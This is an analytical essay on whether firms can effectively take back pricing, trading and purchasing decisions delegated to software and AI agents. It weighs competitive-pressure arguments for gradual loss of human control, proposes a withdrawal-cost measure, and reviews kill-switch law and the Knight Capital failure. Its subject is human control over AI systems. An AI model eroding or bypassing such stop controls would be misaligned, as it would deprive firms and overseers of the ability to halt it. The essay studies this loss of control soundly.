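# Whether firms can take back economic decisions they have handed to AI: legal rights, competitive costs and the evidence from automated markets

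## The argument and the decisions it concerns

Firms have let computers make commercial decisions since at least the 1980s, when airlines began using forecasts to limit how many cheap seats they sold and brokers began using programs to trade baskets of shares. Software now also sets prices in online shops and hotels, and some companies give purchasing work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. In each case the firm delegates economic decisions, letting software make them and carry them out without a person approving each one.

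A firm that delegates decisions to AI normally keeps the right to take them back. It owns the software or rents it under a contract it can end, and somebody can switch the system off. Several writers on the risks of AI doubt that this right is worth much. They argue that competition will keep firms from using it, because a firm that returned a decision to people while its rivals left theirs to machines would lose too much business. If they are right, people could lose control of much of the economy without any change in the law and without any machine disobeying an instruction. But the argument depends on costs, which vary a great deal between firms, so it may hold in some markets and not in others.

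### Three delegated decisions

Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses software that checks five competitors' prices every hour and sets each of the shop's 8,000 prices just below the lowest of them, but never below a set floor. The owner chose the rule and the floor, but no person chose the resulting prices, such as €31.40 for a kettle at three in the afternoon. The owner can turn the software off in a minute, but would then have to keep 8,000 prices up to date by hand.

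Trading algorithms make decisions on a shorter timescale. If a pension fund offered half a million shares at once, their price would fall, so its broker uses a program to split the order into several hundred smaller ones and choose the timing, size and price limit of each. Other algorithms choose what to buy and sell. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance on algorithmic trading in February 2026. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the regulator counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines even one parameter of an order, beyond routing it or processing it afterwards. This applies even if a person intervenes before the order is sent. The definition therefore includes some trading where the decision has not been delegated, such as when a trader approves every order that a program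 proposes.

Purchasing by AI agents is the newest of these arrangements. A manufacturer might give an agent its stock records, a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit. The agent finds that the factory will run out of a bearing in three weeks, asks four suppliers for quotes, bargains over the delivery date and places the order. To take this work back, the manufacturer needs buyers who know the parts and the suppliers, and it may have let those people go.

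### How much software decides now

Trading is by far the most automated of the three. CMS reports ESMA's view that professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception. A-Team Insight's *ASIC Proposes Modernised Market Integrity Rules for Trading Systems and AI* gives figures from ASIC, Australia's regulator. Algorithms account for around 85% of share trading and 94% of trading in futures on the SPI 200, an Australian share index, but only 46% in three-year Treasury contracts. Australia's stockbrokers dispute the 85% figure. Financial Newswire's *Stockbrokers challenge ASIC on algorithmic trading* reports that their association also wants to keep designated trading representatives, the people answerable for a broker's orders, as a "last line of defence". Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. Under a definition as broad as ESMA's, an order that a client phones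 in to a broker counts as algorithmic if a program then splits it into smaller orders.

Most of these algorithms are not AI agents, and financial firms treat the two very differently. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked about agents in their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, mostly to advise people. But 46% had systems that carry out actions within fixed rules, a limited form of delegation, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve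 outcomes for customers.

Even large firms such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* story of November 2026 that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The regulators' survey is small and relies on what firms report about themselves. It also does not show whether autonomy has changed since the 2024 edition, because that edition counted uses of AI and the current one counts firms. The 2% of uses that involved fully autonomous decisions in 2024, as reported by The Stack, is therefore not comparable with the current 2% of firms.

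Pricing lies somewhere between. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) draws on answers about pricing that more than 1,600 firms gave to a Bank of England survey in the three months to January 2026. In consumer-facing sectors, 21% of firms used algorithms, sometimes with AI, to adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices. Firms expected that share to reach 31% within a year. The survey treats simpler methods separately, such as peak and off-peak fares or automatic changes when stock runs low. The 21% is therefore only a rough guide to delegation, because some of these firms may have a manager who approves each change, while some firms with simple rules have no one checking.

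Hotels change their prices much more often than average. The share of British room rates that change at least once a month rose from around 15% in 2005 to roughly 80%, although a manager with a spreadsheet could change prices that often. Lombardelli and Patel suspect that concern for reputation keeps British firms from using dynamic pricing more than technology does. British consumers are more likely than those in other countries to think dynamic pricing unfair, and firms may fear a backlash.

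There is no comparable figure for purchasing, because the large official surveys ask about AI in general. A European Central Bank study of some 6,000 firms found that about 70% of euro area firms used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). The US Census Bureau found that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The gap between the euro area and US figures probably has more to do with what each survey counts as use than with the two economies. Neither survey shows how many firms let an agent place orders, though the 7% suggests that few euro area firms depend on one yet.

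### The premises

The argument against the right to stop runs as follows.

1. AI makes some economic decisions better or faster than people do.
2. Rival firms hand those decisions to AI.
3. A firm that returns them to people, while its rivals do not, loses profit.
4. The loss is larger than the firm can bear.
5. So the firm leaves its right to stop unused.

The first four are empirical, and someone with the right data could check each of them for a particular firm. The fifth is the conclusion, which follows from the others if firms avoid losses they cannot survive. Few people would dispute that assumption.

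The later premises may not follow from the earlier ones. Premises 1 and 2 can both be true while premise 3 is false. A program may set prices better than a shopkeeper does, but the improvement may be worth less than the program's licence fee, or customers may come to the shop for its advice and hardly look at the price. Premise 3 also depends on rivals continuing to use the software. If they all stopped when the firm did, the firm would lose whatever efficiency the software had added, but it would not lose customers to a faster competitor.

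The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is even larger. Suppose the kitchen shop makes a profit of €400,000 a year, and pricing by hand would cost it €100,000 a year in wages and lost sales. Premise 3 is true of this shop but premise 4 is false, because the owner would lose a quarter of the profit and still be in business. If pricing by hand cost €500,000 a year instead, the shop would run at a loss and sooner or later close. The argument needs costs on roughly that scale, and evidence that AI makes money for firms does not by itself establish them. Effective revocability means that a firm can stop and stay in business at a cost it can bear. The shop would have this in the first case, but only a right to stop in the second.

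The adoption figures bear on premise 2. Nearly everyone else in the market would still be using algorithms if a stockbroker gave them up, but a British retailer that gave up market-responsive pricing would, going by the average, join the four in five firms that do not use it. Averages can mislead here, since a hotel competes with nearby hotels, whose adoption may differ from that of the service sector as a whole. Still, for most shops today premise 2 is at best partly true, and for autonomous AI agents in finance it is hardly true.

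Defenders of the argument can accept this, because it is mostly a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) says that firms and consumers have so far delegated only a small number of choices, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation, and that individual people still guide most economic activity. Low adoption in 2026 is not evidence against a prediction about what happens once adoption is high. Testing that prediction requires looking at markets where rivals delegated decisions long ago.

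### Earlier and later versions

The idea is older than language models. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In it he quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He was dismayed to learn that it came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The passage describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy despised Kaczynski but thought the reasoning had some merit.

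That version includes premise 1 and an extreme form of premise 4, but everyone comes to need the machines without any pressure from competitors.

Competition between firms is central to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper concerns how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Under the heading "Competitive Pressure", they argue that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". The word "potentially" qualifies premise 4. In the paper's summary, they drop this qualification and write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They cite earlier work for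 the claim that AI will decide well, but they do not estimate how large the disadvantage would be, which they would need to do to support the stronger claim.

Kulveit and colleagues add two mechanisms that would raise the cost of going back over time. The first, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, is that firms and workers stop investing in a human skill once a task looks likely to be automated, so the skill shrinks even before automation happens. The second is regulation. An employer pays social security contributions and must meet minimum wages and safety standards for a person, but bears few comparable costs for an AI system. Part of the AI system's advantage would then come from tax and labour law, which a government could change. They doubt that it would, since companies that profit from AI could use their money to shape policy.

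Two months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security. Hendrycks is the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their section "Erosion of Control" makes the same central argument about competition. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do, and managers give way to machines because holding out "courts immediate economic disadvantage". The section then turns to dependence. Once AI systems set the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to take over again. Eventually, essential markets and infrastructure cannot do without AI, much as a country cannot shut off its power grid without immense harm.

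The comparison with the grid returns to the older idea of dependence in Joy's essay, and it fits poorly with the argument about competitors. A factory stays on the grid because it cannot run without electricity, whatever its rivals do. If switching AI off is costly because rivals would keep using it, a rule requiring the whole market to switch off could remove much of that cost. But if firms depend on AI as a factory depends on electricity, the same rule would make things worse, because nobody would be left to keep goods moving. Hendrycks and colleagues do not distinguish between the two problems and measure neither.

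British finance shows some signs of dependence. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey rate as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms said they understand these outside systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, 凤凰网 reports. A bank can switch off a system it does not understand, but doing the system's work afterwards is harder. The figures are weak evidence about prices or trades, however, because they cover AI of every sort, including office software and coding tools.

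Others expect firms to stay in control for commercial reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that poorly controlled AI systems will make too many errors to be good business. Their argument goes against premise 2, and also against premise 1 if "better" has to include the cost of mistakes. The big banks' caution fits this view, but it fits the opposing view about as well, since a bank that does not yet trust an agent with its trades may trust the next one, and its competitors may do so sooner.

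## Telling a right to withdraw from an ability to withdraw

A firm that has handed decisions to an AI agent can return them to humans only if it has both the right to stop using the agent and the means to carry on without it.

A delegation has formal revocability if the firm has the legal and contractual right to end it and a technical way to stop the system. It has effective revocability if the firm can end it and stay in business at a cost it can bear. Contracts and stop controls settle most questions about formal revocability. Inside a firm, formal revocability takes almost no effort to secure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. A subordinate's freedom to decide then depends on an informal understanding that the boss will not interfere, and the owner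 of the kitchen shop has no such understanding with the pricing software.

Both kinds of revocability concern future decisions. Whether a firm can undo past ones is a separate matter, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls reversibility. Its examples of irreversible tasks include executing a trade and sending an email. A broker may be able to stop a trading program within a second but would still own every share it bought. A publisher could throw away every draft an AI system wrote last week and have nobody to write new ones.

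### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar gap between people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model shows how a boss can keep her formal authority but lose much of her real authority, even if no one disobeys her.

A boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike at first, or choose none. The project that earns the boss the most may not be the one that suits the subordinate best, and some projects are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. Both investigate, and the boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability only by putting in more effort. The subordinate then makes a recommendation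 and the boss decides.

If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite and overrules him if he proposed something else. If she has learned nothing and he has, she approves his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and her own guess might be a disaster. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. Let V be the profit from her favourite project, and α the fraction of V that she can expect from his. Her expected payoff is then

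E·V + (1 − E)·e·α·V − the cost of her investigation.

Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The boss has the right to decide in every case, but she chooses for herself in only 20% of them. She approves the subordinate's choice in 72%, and in the other 8% they do nothing.

In the model, the boss stops investigating when a little more effort would no longer be worthwhile. The benefit of that effort is proportional to (1 − αe)V, so it shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and his interests move closer to hers. An owner whose pricing software seldom makes mistakes likewise has little reason to study prices, and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to overrule it. A boss with many subordinates also learns less about each of them, and she is more likely to approve a project after a cursory look if it will be profitable only for a short time. The shop owner, with 8,000 prices that change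 every hour, is both overloaded and short of time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, adds that people who review a system's actions need the competence to judge them and a practical ability to refuse.

One of the main reasons for delegating in Aghion and Tirole's model does not apply to software. In the model, a subordinate works harder when his boss interferes less, but pricing software has no motivation that being overruled could reduce.

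Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI systems that firms rent. Managers still sign off on decisions, but a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority over those decisions. The firm can change its prompts and procedures, but not the training through which the vendor set the system's priorities. Park tested several language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, varying the circumstances to see whether the recommendation would change. Meta's Llama model was much less flexible after this kind of training than before it. A firm that dislikes how a rented system decides may therefore be unable to adjust it, and would then have to change vendor or withdraw.

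Aghion and Tirole come closest to the AI case in a short passage on "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without asking first and the boss can stop him afterwards at a cost. She does so only when more than that cost is at stake. If stopping him costs €50,000, she lets a €20,000 mistake stand and reverses a €200,000 one. The model takes the cost as given and assumes she can always pay it, so it doesn't cover what happens if the cost exceeds everything the firm has. It also includes only one firm, so it cannot explain why the cost of taking authority back might rise as competitors delegate.

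In *Power Inside the Firm and the Market*, Marin and Verdier (2006) object that the model neglects the firm's market, so they add one in which many firms sell competing varieties of a product. The profit at stake inside each firm then depends on how hard the firms compete, and bosses hand over formal authority only when that profit is moderate. When it is low, a boss investigates so little that her subordinate has real authority anyway. When it is high, she investigates so closely that he would make no effort even if the decision were formally his. Over a range of levels of competition, the same market can settle with either every firm delegating or none.

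In this model, competition can push firms away from delegation as well as towards it, and the evidence on human managers is also mixed. A review of pricing research by the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2023) cites two studies that found more delegation where competition was stronger. It also cites later work by Marin and Verdier, which found that German and Austrian firms tended to centralise decisions as competition intensified. Software differs from human managers in many ways, but these findings are a reason to estimate the effect of competition separately for each market.

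### Measuring the cost of withdrawal

None of these works measures what it would cost a firm to take decisions back. The measure proposed here is new, though its parts are ordinary accounting. A firm's withdrawal cost is

C = L + R + F.

L is the profit the firm loses while people make the decisions. Each year's loss is the profit it would have made with the software minus the profit it makes with people, discounted to today's money. These profits account for the wages of the people who take over and the licence fee the firm no longer pays, so L can be negative if the software was a bad bargain. R is the one-off cost of rebuilding fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, data and procedures needed for people to do the work again. F is any fee for leaving a contract early.

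A firm is able to withdraw only if C stays within B, the losses it can absorb before it becomes insolvent or changes owner. Because C treats forgone profit as a loss, B has to include the profit the firm would have earned by carrying on. B also includes cash, unused credit and whatever the owners would be willing to put in. The kitchen shop makes a profit of €400,000 a year, so if it has €150,000 in the bank and no other resources, its B over one year is about €550,000. C has to stay within B at every date, since a firm can run out of money in March even if the year as a whole looks affordable.

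The firm would survive withdrawal if C is smaller than B, but its owners may give up long before its survival is at risk. A family might accept three years of low profits to regain control of its pricing, while the shareholders of a listed company might replace the managers after two bad quarters. Even a loss the owners would tolerate may not be worth taking if the avoided errors, customer goodwill and independence from a supplier are worth less than C.

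Premise 4, that the loss is larger than the firm can bear, is about survival. It also depends on the owners' patience, because managers who expect to lose their jobs over a withdrawal will not attempt one. But a firm that could afford to withdraw and decides it is not worth the money still controls the decision. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives a result called the "Irreversibility of Automation". Once AI is cheaper than people after allowing for risk, the best division of work never moves back towards people. The proof assumes that switching costs are negligible, and that the cost of people and the firm's other constraints stay the same. Despite the name, nothing prevents such a firm from going back, though it would be choosing the more expensive method. The paper does add that firms which delay adopting AI fall further behind on cost over time, which would make L larger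 for a firm that withdrew alone and stayed out for years.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

C needs to be calculated twice, once for a firm that withdraws alone and once for all competing firms withdrawing together, because the results can be very different. Both calculations use a baseline in which every firm goes on delegating. If one firm withdraws alone, its rivals keep their software, and L includes the customers they win from it. If all the firms withdraw, L consists mainly of lost efficiency, and firms can often pass part of that loss on to customers because their rivals' costs have risen too. However, R may be higher than for a lone withdrawal, because every firm is looking for the same experienced buyers or traders at the same time.

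If "high" means more than B and "low" means comfortably less, three combinations matter most.

| C alone | C together | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Coordination problem | A dealer who quotes share prices by hand loses to faster dealers, but would keep its share of the business if all quoted by hand. |
| High | High | Dependence on the technology | A parcel company cannot route a million parcels a day by hand, whatever its rivals do. |
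| Low | Low | The right to withdraw is real | A furniture maker whose agent places 40 orders a month can give the work back to its buyer. |

A rule that made every firm stop would help the dealer but severely harm the parcel company, which can't operate without its software. The remaining possibility is that withdrawing costs a firm little if it acts alone but a lot if every firm withdraws. If pricing software keeps prices high across a market, one firm could drop it and still benefit from its rivals' high prices. If all of them dropped it, they would lose profit and their customers would be better off.

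Experiments with consumers can measure the cost of quitting alone separately from the cost of quitting together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up a social media platform for four weeks. To quit alone, active users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $24 and $6, respectively, for all participating students at their university to quit, themselves included, so the average cost of quitting together was negative. By contrast, students put a substantial value on navigation and map apps even when everyone else would lose them too, which is closer to dependence on the technology.

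The amounts themselves don't apply to firms. Only about half of those who started the surveys took part in this stage, and the main reason students gave for staying on the platforms was fear of missing out, which is different from losing sales. Still, the change of sign suggests that the cost of joint withdrawal shouldn't be inferred from the cost of withdrawing alone. Firms too might gain from withdrawing together, for example if they are all paying for faster software mainly to keep up with each other.

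Even if firms could stop together at low cost, they might not stay stopped. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models individual users of AI and finds that sensible individual choices to delegate can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none did. If firms were in that position, any one of them would gain by switching its software back on, so a joint withdrawal would need enforcement. A joint withdrawal might last without enforcement in a market like Marin and Verdier's, which has two stable outcomes.

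### Time and partial withdrawal

The same firm can pass the test over one year and fail it over two, so any claim that a firm can or cannot withdraw should state the period. Suppose pricing by hand costs the shop €500,000 a year, ignoring discounting, rebuilding and fees. After one year C is €500,000 and B is €550,000, so the shop is still open with €50,000 left. Over two years C reaches €1,000,000 but B is only €950,000, so the shop runs out of money during the second year. It can afford to suspend the software for some months, perhaps to investigate a fault, but not to give it up permanently.

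How much notice a firm gets matters as much as how long it needs to withdraw. Suppose the manufacturer with the purchasing agent needs nine months to hire and train buyers. If it has to stop using the agent today, it faces nine months of late deliveries and badly chosen suppliers. With nine months' notice, it can keep the agent ordering while the new buyers learn the work, and the main extra cost is their wages. A firm that could manage a planned withdrawal may therefore be unable to cope with a court order or a sudden breakdown.

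Withdrawal also becomes harder the longer people have been away from the work, because unused skills fade. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a person who loses skill at tasks handed to AI and hands over more of them whenever the AI performs better. The person eventually settles into either doing all the work and becoming highly skilled, or delegating all of it and losing the skill. A small difference at the start can decide which, and better AI makes full delegation more likely.

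In the model, a firm can escape this spiral by reserving a fixed share of the work for people, but a small share preserves little skill. If people delegate a constant share p, their skill settles at (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp) of the maximum, where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ at 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in most of their illustrations, delegating half the work leaves a third of full skill, and delegating 90% leaves about 5%. They don't present the model as calibrated to real people, so these percentages can't be used to set staffing levels. The general pattern still suggests that a firm whose one buyer handles an occasional order by hand may have little skill to fall back on.

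Taking back only some decisions can cost a firm far less than their share of the work would suggest. If customers compare prices on only 300 of the shop's 8,000 products, the software could keep pricing those while the owner prices the other 7,700 by adding a fixed margin to cost, and the shop might lose few sales. Or the owner could price the 300, which one person can manage, and leave the rest to the software. Which option costs less depends on which products benefit most from the software's pricing, and a single figure for C doesn't show this. A firm that cannot afford to take back every decision may well be able to take back the ones it cares about most.

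Asking a manager to approve each of the software's decisions is a partial withdrawal only if the manager has the time and knowledge to decide differently. Otherwise the manager may approve every decision, as the uninformed boss does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### Why an unused right proves little

Firms seldom switch off software that makes money for them. This may be because they cannot afford to, according to the argument from competition, or because they are happy with the results and would leave the software running even if switching it off cost nothing.

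Political scientists have faced the same difficulty with government agencies. In the 1970s, many observers thought American regulators had escaped the control of Congress, because Congress rarely held hearings about them and paid little attention to their budgets and appointments. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran pointed out that an agency doing exactly what Congress wanted would attract just as few hearings. To distinguish the two cases, they compared the Federal Trade Commission's cases from 1964 to 1976 with the political ratings of the senators who oversaw it. The commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law, when these senators were more in favour of consumer activism. They concluded that Congress had considerable influence. The correlation supports this, though the senators and the commission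 might both have been following public opinion.

A shop owner can run a simpler version of this test by raising the price floor and checking that the software's prices stay above it. This would show that the owner controls the software while it runs, but not whether the shop could do without it. Counting how often managers overrule a system is not a much better test. Aghion and Tirole warn that such counts mislead with human subordinates, who stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject. Similarly, managers may rarely overrule software because the firm has set it up to propose only what they accept.

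When C is low, the right to leave holds down a software supplier's fee even if the firm never uses it, because the supplier knows that a price rise would drive the firm away. When C is high, the supplier can charge more, and a firm that keeps paying a steeply rising fee for the same service may be doing so because leaving would be hard.

The most informative firms are those with a strong reason to stop, such as a large trading loss, a fine or a public scandal over prices. If such a firm stopped and stayed in business, its C was below its B. If it carried on, it may have been unable to afford to stop, or it may have found a cheaper fix. Only an estimate of its costs can distinguish the two.

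## Checking the right: contracts, stop controls and trading law

Before estimating what withdrawal would cost, a firm should check that it can stop the software. Five questions cover most of what formal revocability requires.

1. Who may order a stop, at any hour and when the usual manager is away?
2. What does that person do to stop the system, and does it work without the supplier's help?
3. How long does the system go on acting after the order to stop?
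4. What happens to prices already posted, orders still open and contracts already agreed?
5. What notice and fees does the supplier's contract impose, and which data does the firm get back?

Firms can easily overlook the effects that remain after they stop a system. If the owner of the kitchen shop turns off the pricing software, the website will keep showing the software's last prices. If a fault has put the €31.40 kettle on sale for €3.14, it will stay at that price until somebody loads a saved list of ordinary prices. Stopping a purchasing agent can leave other problems, such as a supplier holding stock for an order that the agent was about to confirm.

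### Suppliers and platforms

A firm can usually stop using rented software long before it can stop paying for it. Suppose the shop's licence costs €2,000 a month and has seven months to run. If the owner switches the software off today, the shop still owes €14,000. This is the exit fee F in the withdrawal cost formula, and it cancels the saving on licence fees that L would otherwise include for those months. The fee is small compared with the cost of pricing by hand. As adopted, the EU's Data Act of 2023 lets customers of cloud services, which can include rented software, leave on no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. It bans switching charges from January 2027, although a supplier may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

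The data may be worth more to the firm than the fee. To price by hand, the firm needs to know what sold at which price and what competitors were charging at the time, and the supplier may hold the only copy. The firm also needs a log of what the system decided and on what information, because running the system again later may not reproduce the decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) gives an example from an experiment with credit data. A routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold, so an auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the original refusal. A supplier's update can have this effect even if the lender has changed nothing. If a firm waits until the contract ends to ask for its records, some of them may never have been kept.

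Some firms also need the supplier's help to stop the system. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that outsourcing contracts should let a trading firm suspend or end algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or intervention. The briefing isn't binding, and it accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a system it rents and may have to rely on the supplier's commitments to meet some technical requirements. But a supplier's promise to stop the system protects a firm less than being able to stop it directly, especially if the same fault has hit all the supplier's customers at once.

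An agent that works through accounts on other companies' websites depends on those companies too. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an account holder may have an AI agent do what she is allowed to do by hand. In their model, a platform that can block agents at will discourages investment in them, because once a user and an agent's supplier have spent money adapting to the platform, it can threaten to shut them out and demand a share of the gains. A platform may have good reasons to block an agent, such as preventing fraud or protecting other users' privacy. Zhang and Xu favour protecting access for agents that meet certified standards, including that the user can revoke the agent's authority. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate how often platforms behave this way.

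A platform could use its veto to block the manufacturer's purchasing agent without notice. If a parts marketplace did this on Monday morning, somebody would have to place Monday's orders by hand. The manufacturer could also find it hard to withdraw a system. If a large customer accepted quotes only from systems that reply within two seconds, the manufacturer could still switch off its quoting software, but it would lose that customer. The lost profit would belong in L even though no contract includes a fee.

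### What European trading law requires

The law on stopping is most developed in securities trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets detailed standards for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. A firm must have "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything. Compliance staff must be able to use the kill functionality themselves or have contact at all times with someone who can.

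ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures across several systems rather than one switch. But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

Other parts of RTS 6 apply before anyone makes that decision. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must act as soon as possible afterwards. Because a program can send thousands of orders while a person is still reading the alert, a separate control counts how many times a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a preset number, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must test its arrangements for doing so every year.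 It remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements even if it buys or rents the software.

Supervisors have found compliance decent but uneven. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, national regulators and ESMA examined pre-trade controls, the limits that block an order before it reaches the market. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority checked ten firms that trade on their own account. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. However, firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. Some firms'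 self-assessments left out IT outsourcing.

These results are reassuring about firms' ability to keep bad orders out of the market, but they provide little evidence about firms' ability to stop an algorithm. ESMA's exercise concerned pre-trade controls, and the FCA's published findings do not cover kill functions. Neither gives the time a firm takes to shut down a faulty algorithm.

### Knight Capital

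On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital, which handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, took about 45 minutes to stop a malfunctioning automated trading system. The episode nearly destroyed the firm. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

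Knight had an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. That server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag activated it again on the eighth server.

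Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. But in 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after the requests were filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had several chances to stop this sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. While the router was still trading, technicians looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working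 properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

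Knight had the right to stop its own router, but it had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of its trading groups already used an automatic stop for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight had the technology. A limit on repeated executions, as RTS 6 now requires, might have stopped the router in seconds if Knight had set it low enough.

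The case is good evidence that a firm can fail the first check without knowing it. It does not support the argument from competition, because nothing in the SEC's account suggests that Knight kept the router running for fear of losing business to rivals.

American law already required better controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

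The rule focuses on preventing bad orders and has no explicit equivalent of the European kill function, but the SEC still treated Knight's lack of guidance on when to disconnect as part of its violation. A written compliance system is a poor substitute for a rehearsal. Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and found them satisfactory, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

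### The reach of the AI Act

Most pricing and purchasing software falls outside any such regime. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a general rule on human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, sorting job applications and safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk uses. Trading with AI is not currently on the list, as ESMA's briefing confirms, although the list is reviewed every year. Ordinary retail pricing and business purchasing are not listed either, so Article 14 does not require a stop control for the software that handles them. It may require one for AI that assesses risk and sets premiums for individuals' life and health insurance, which is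 the main pricing use on the list.

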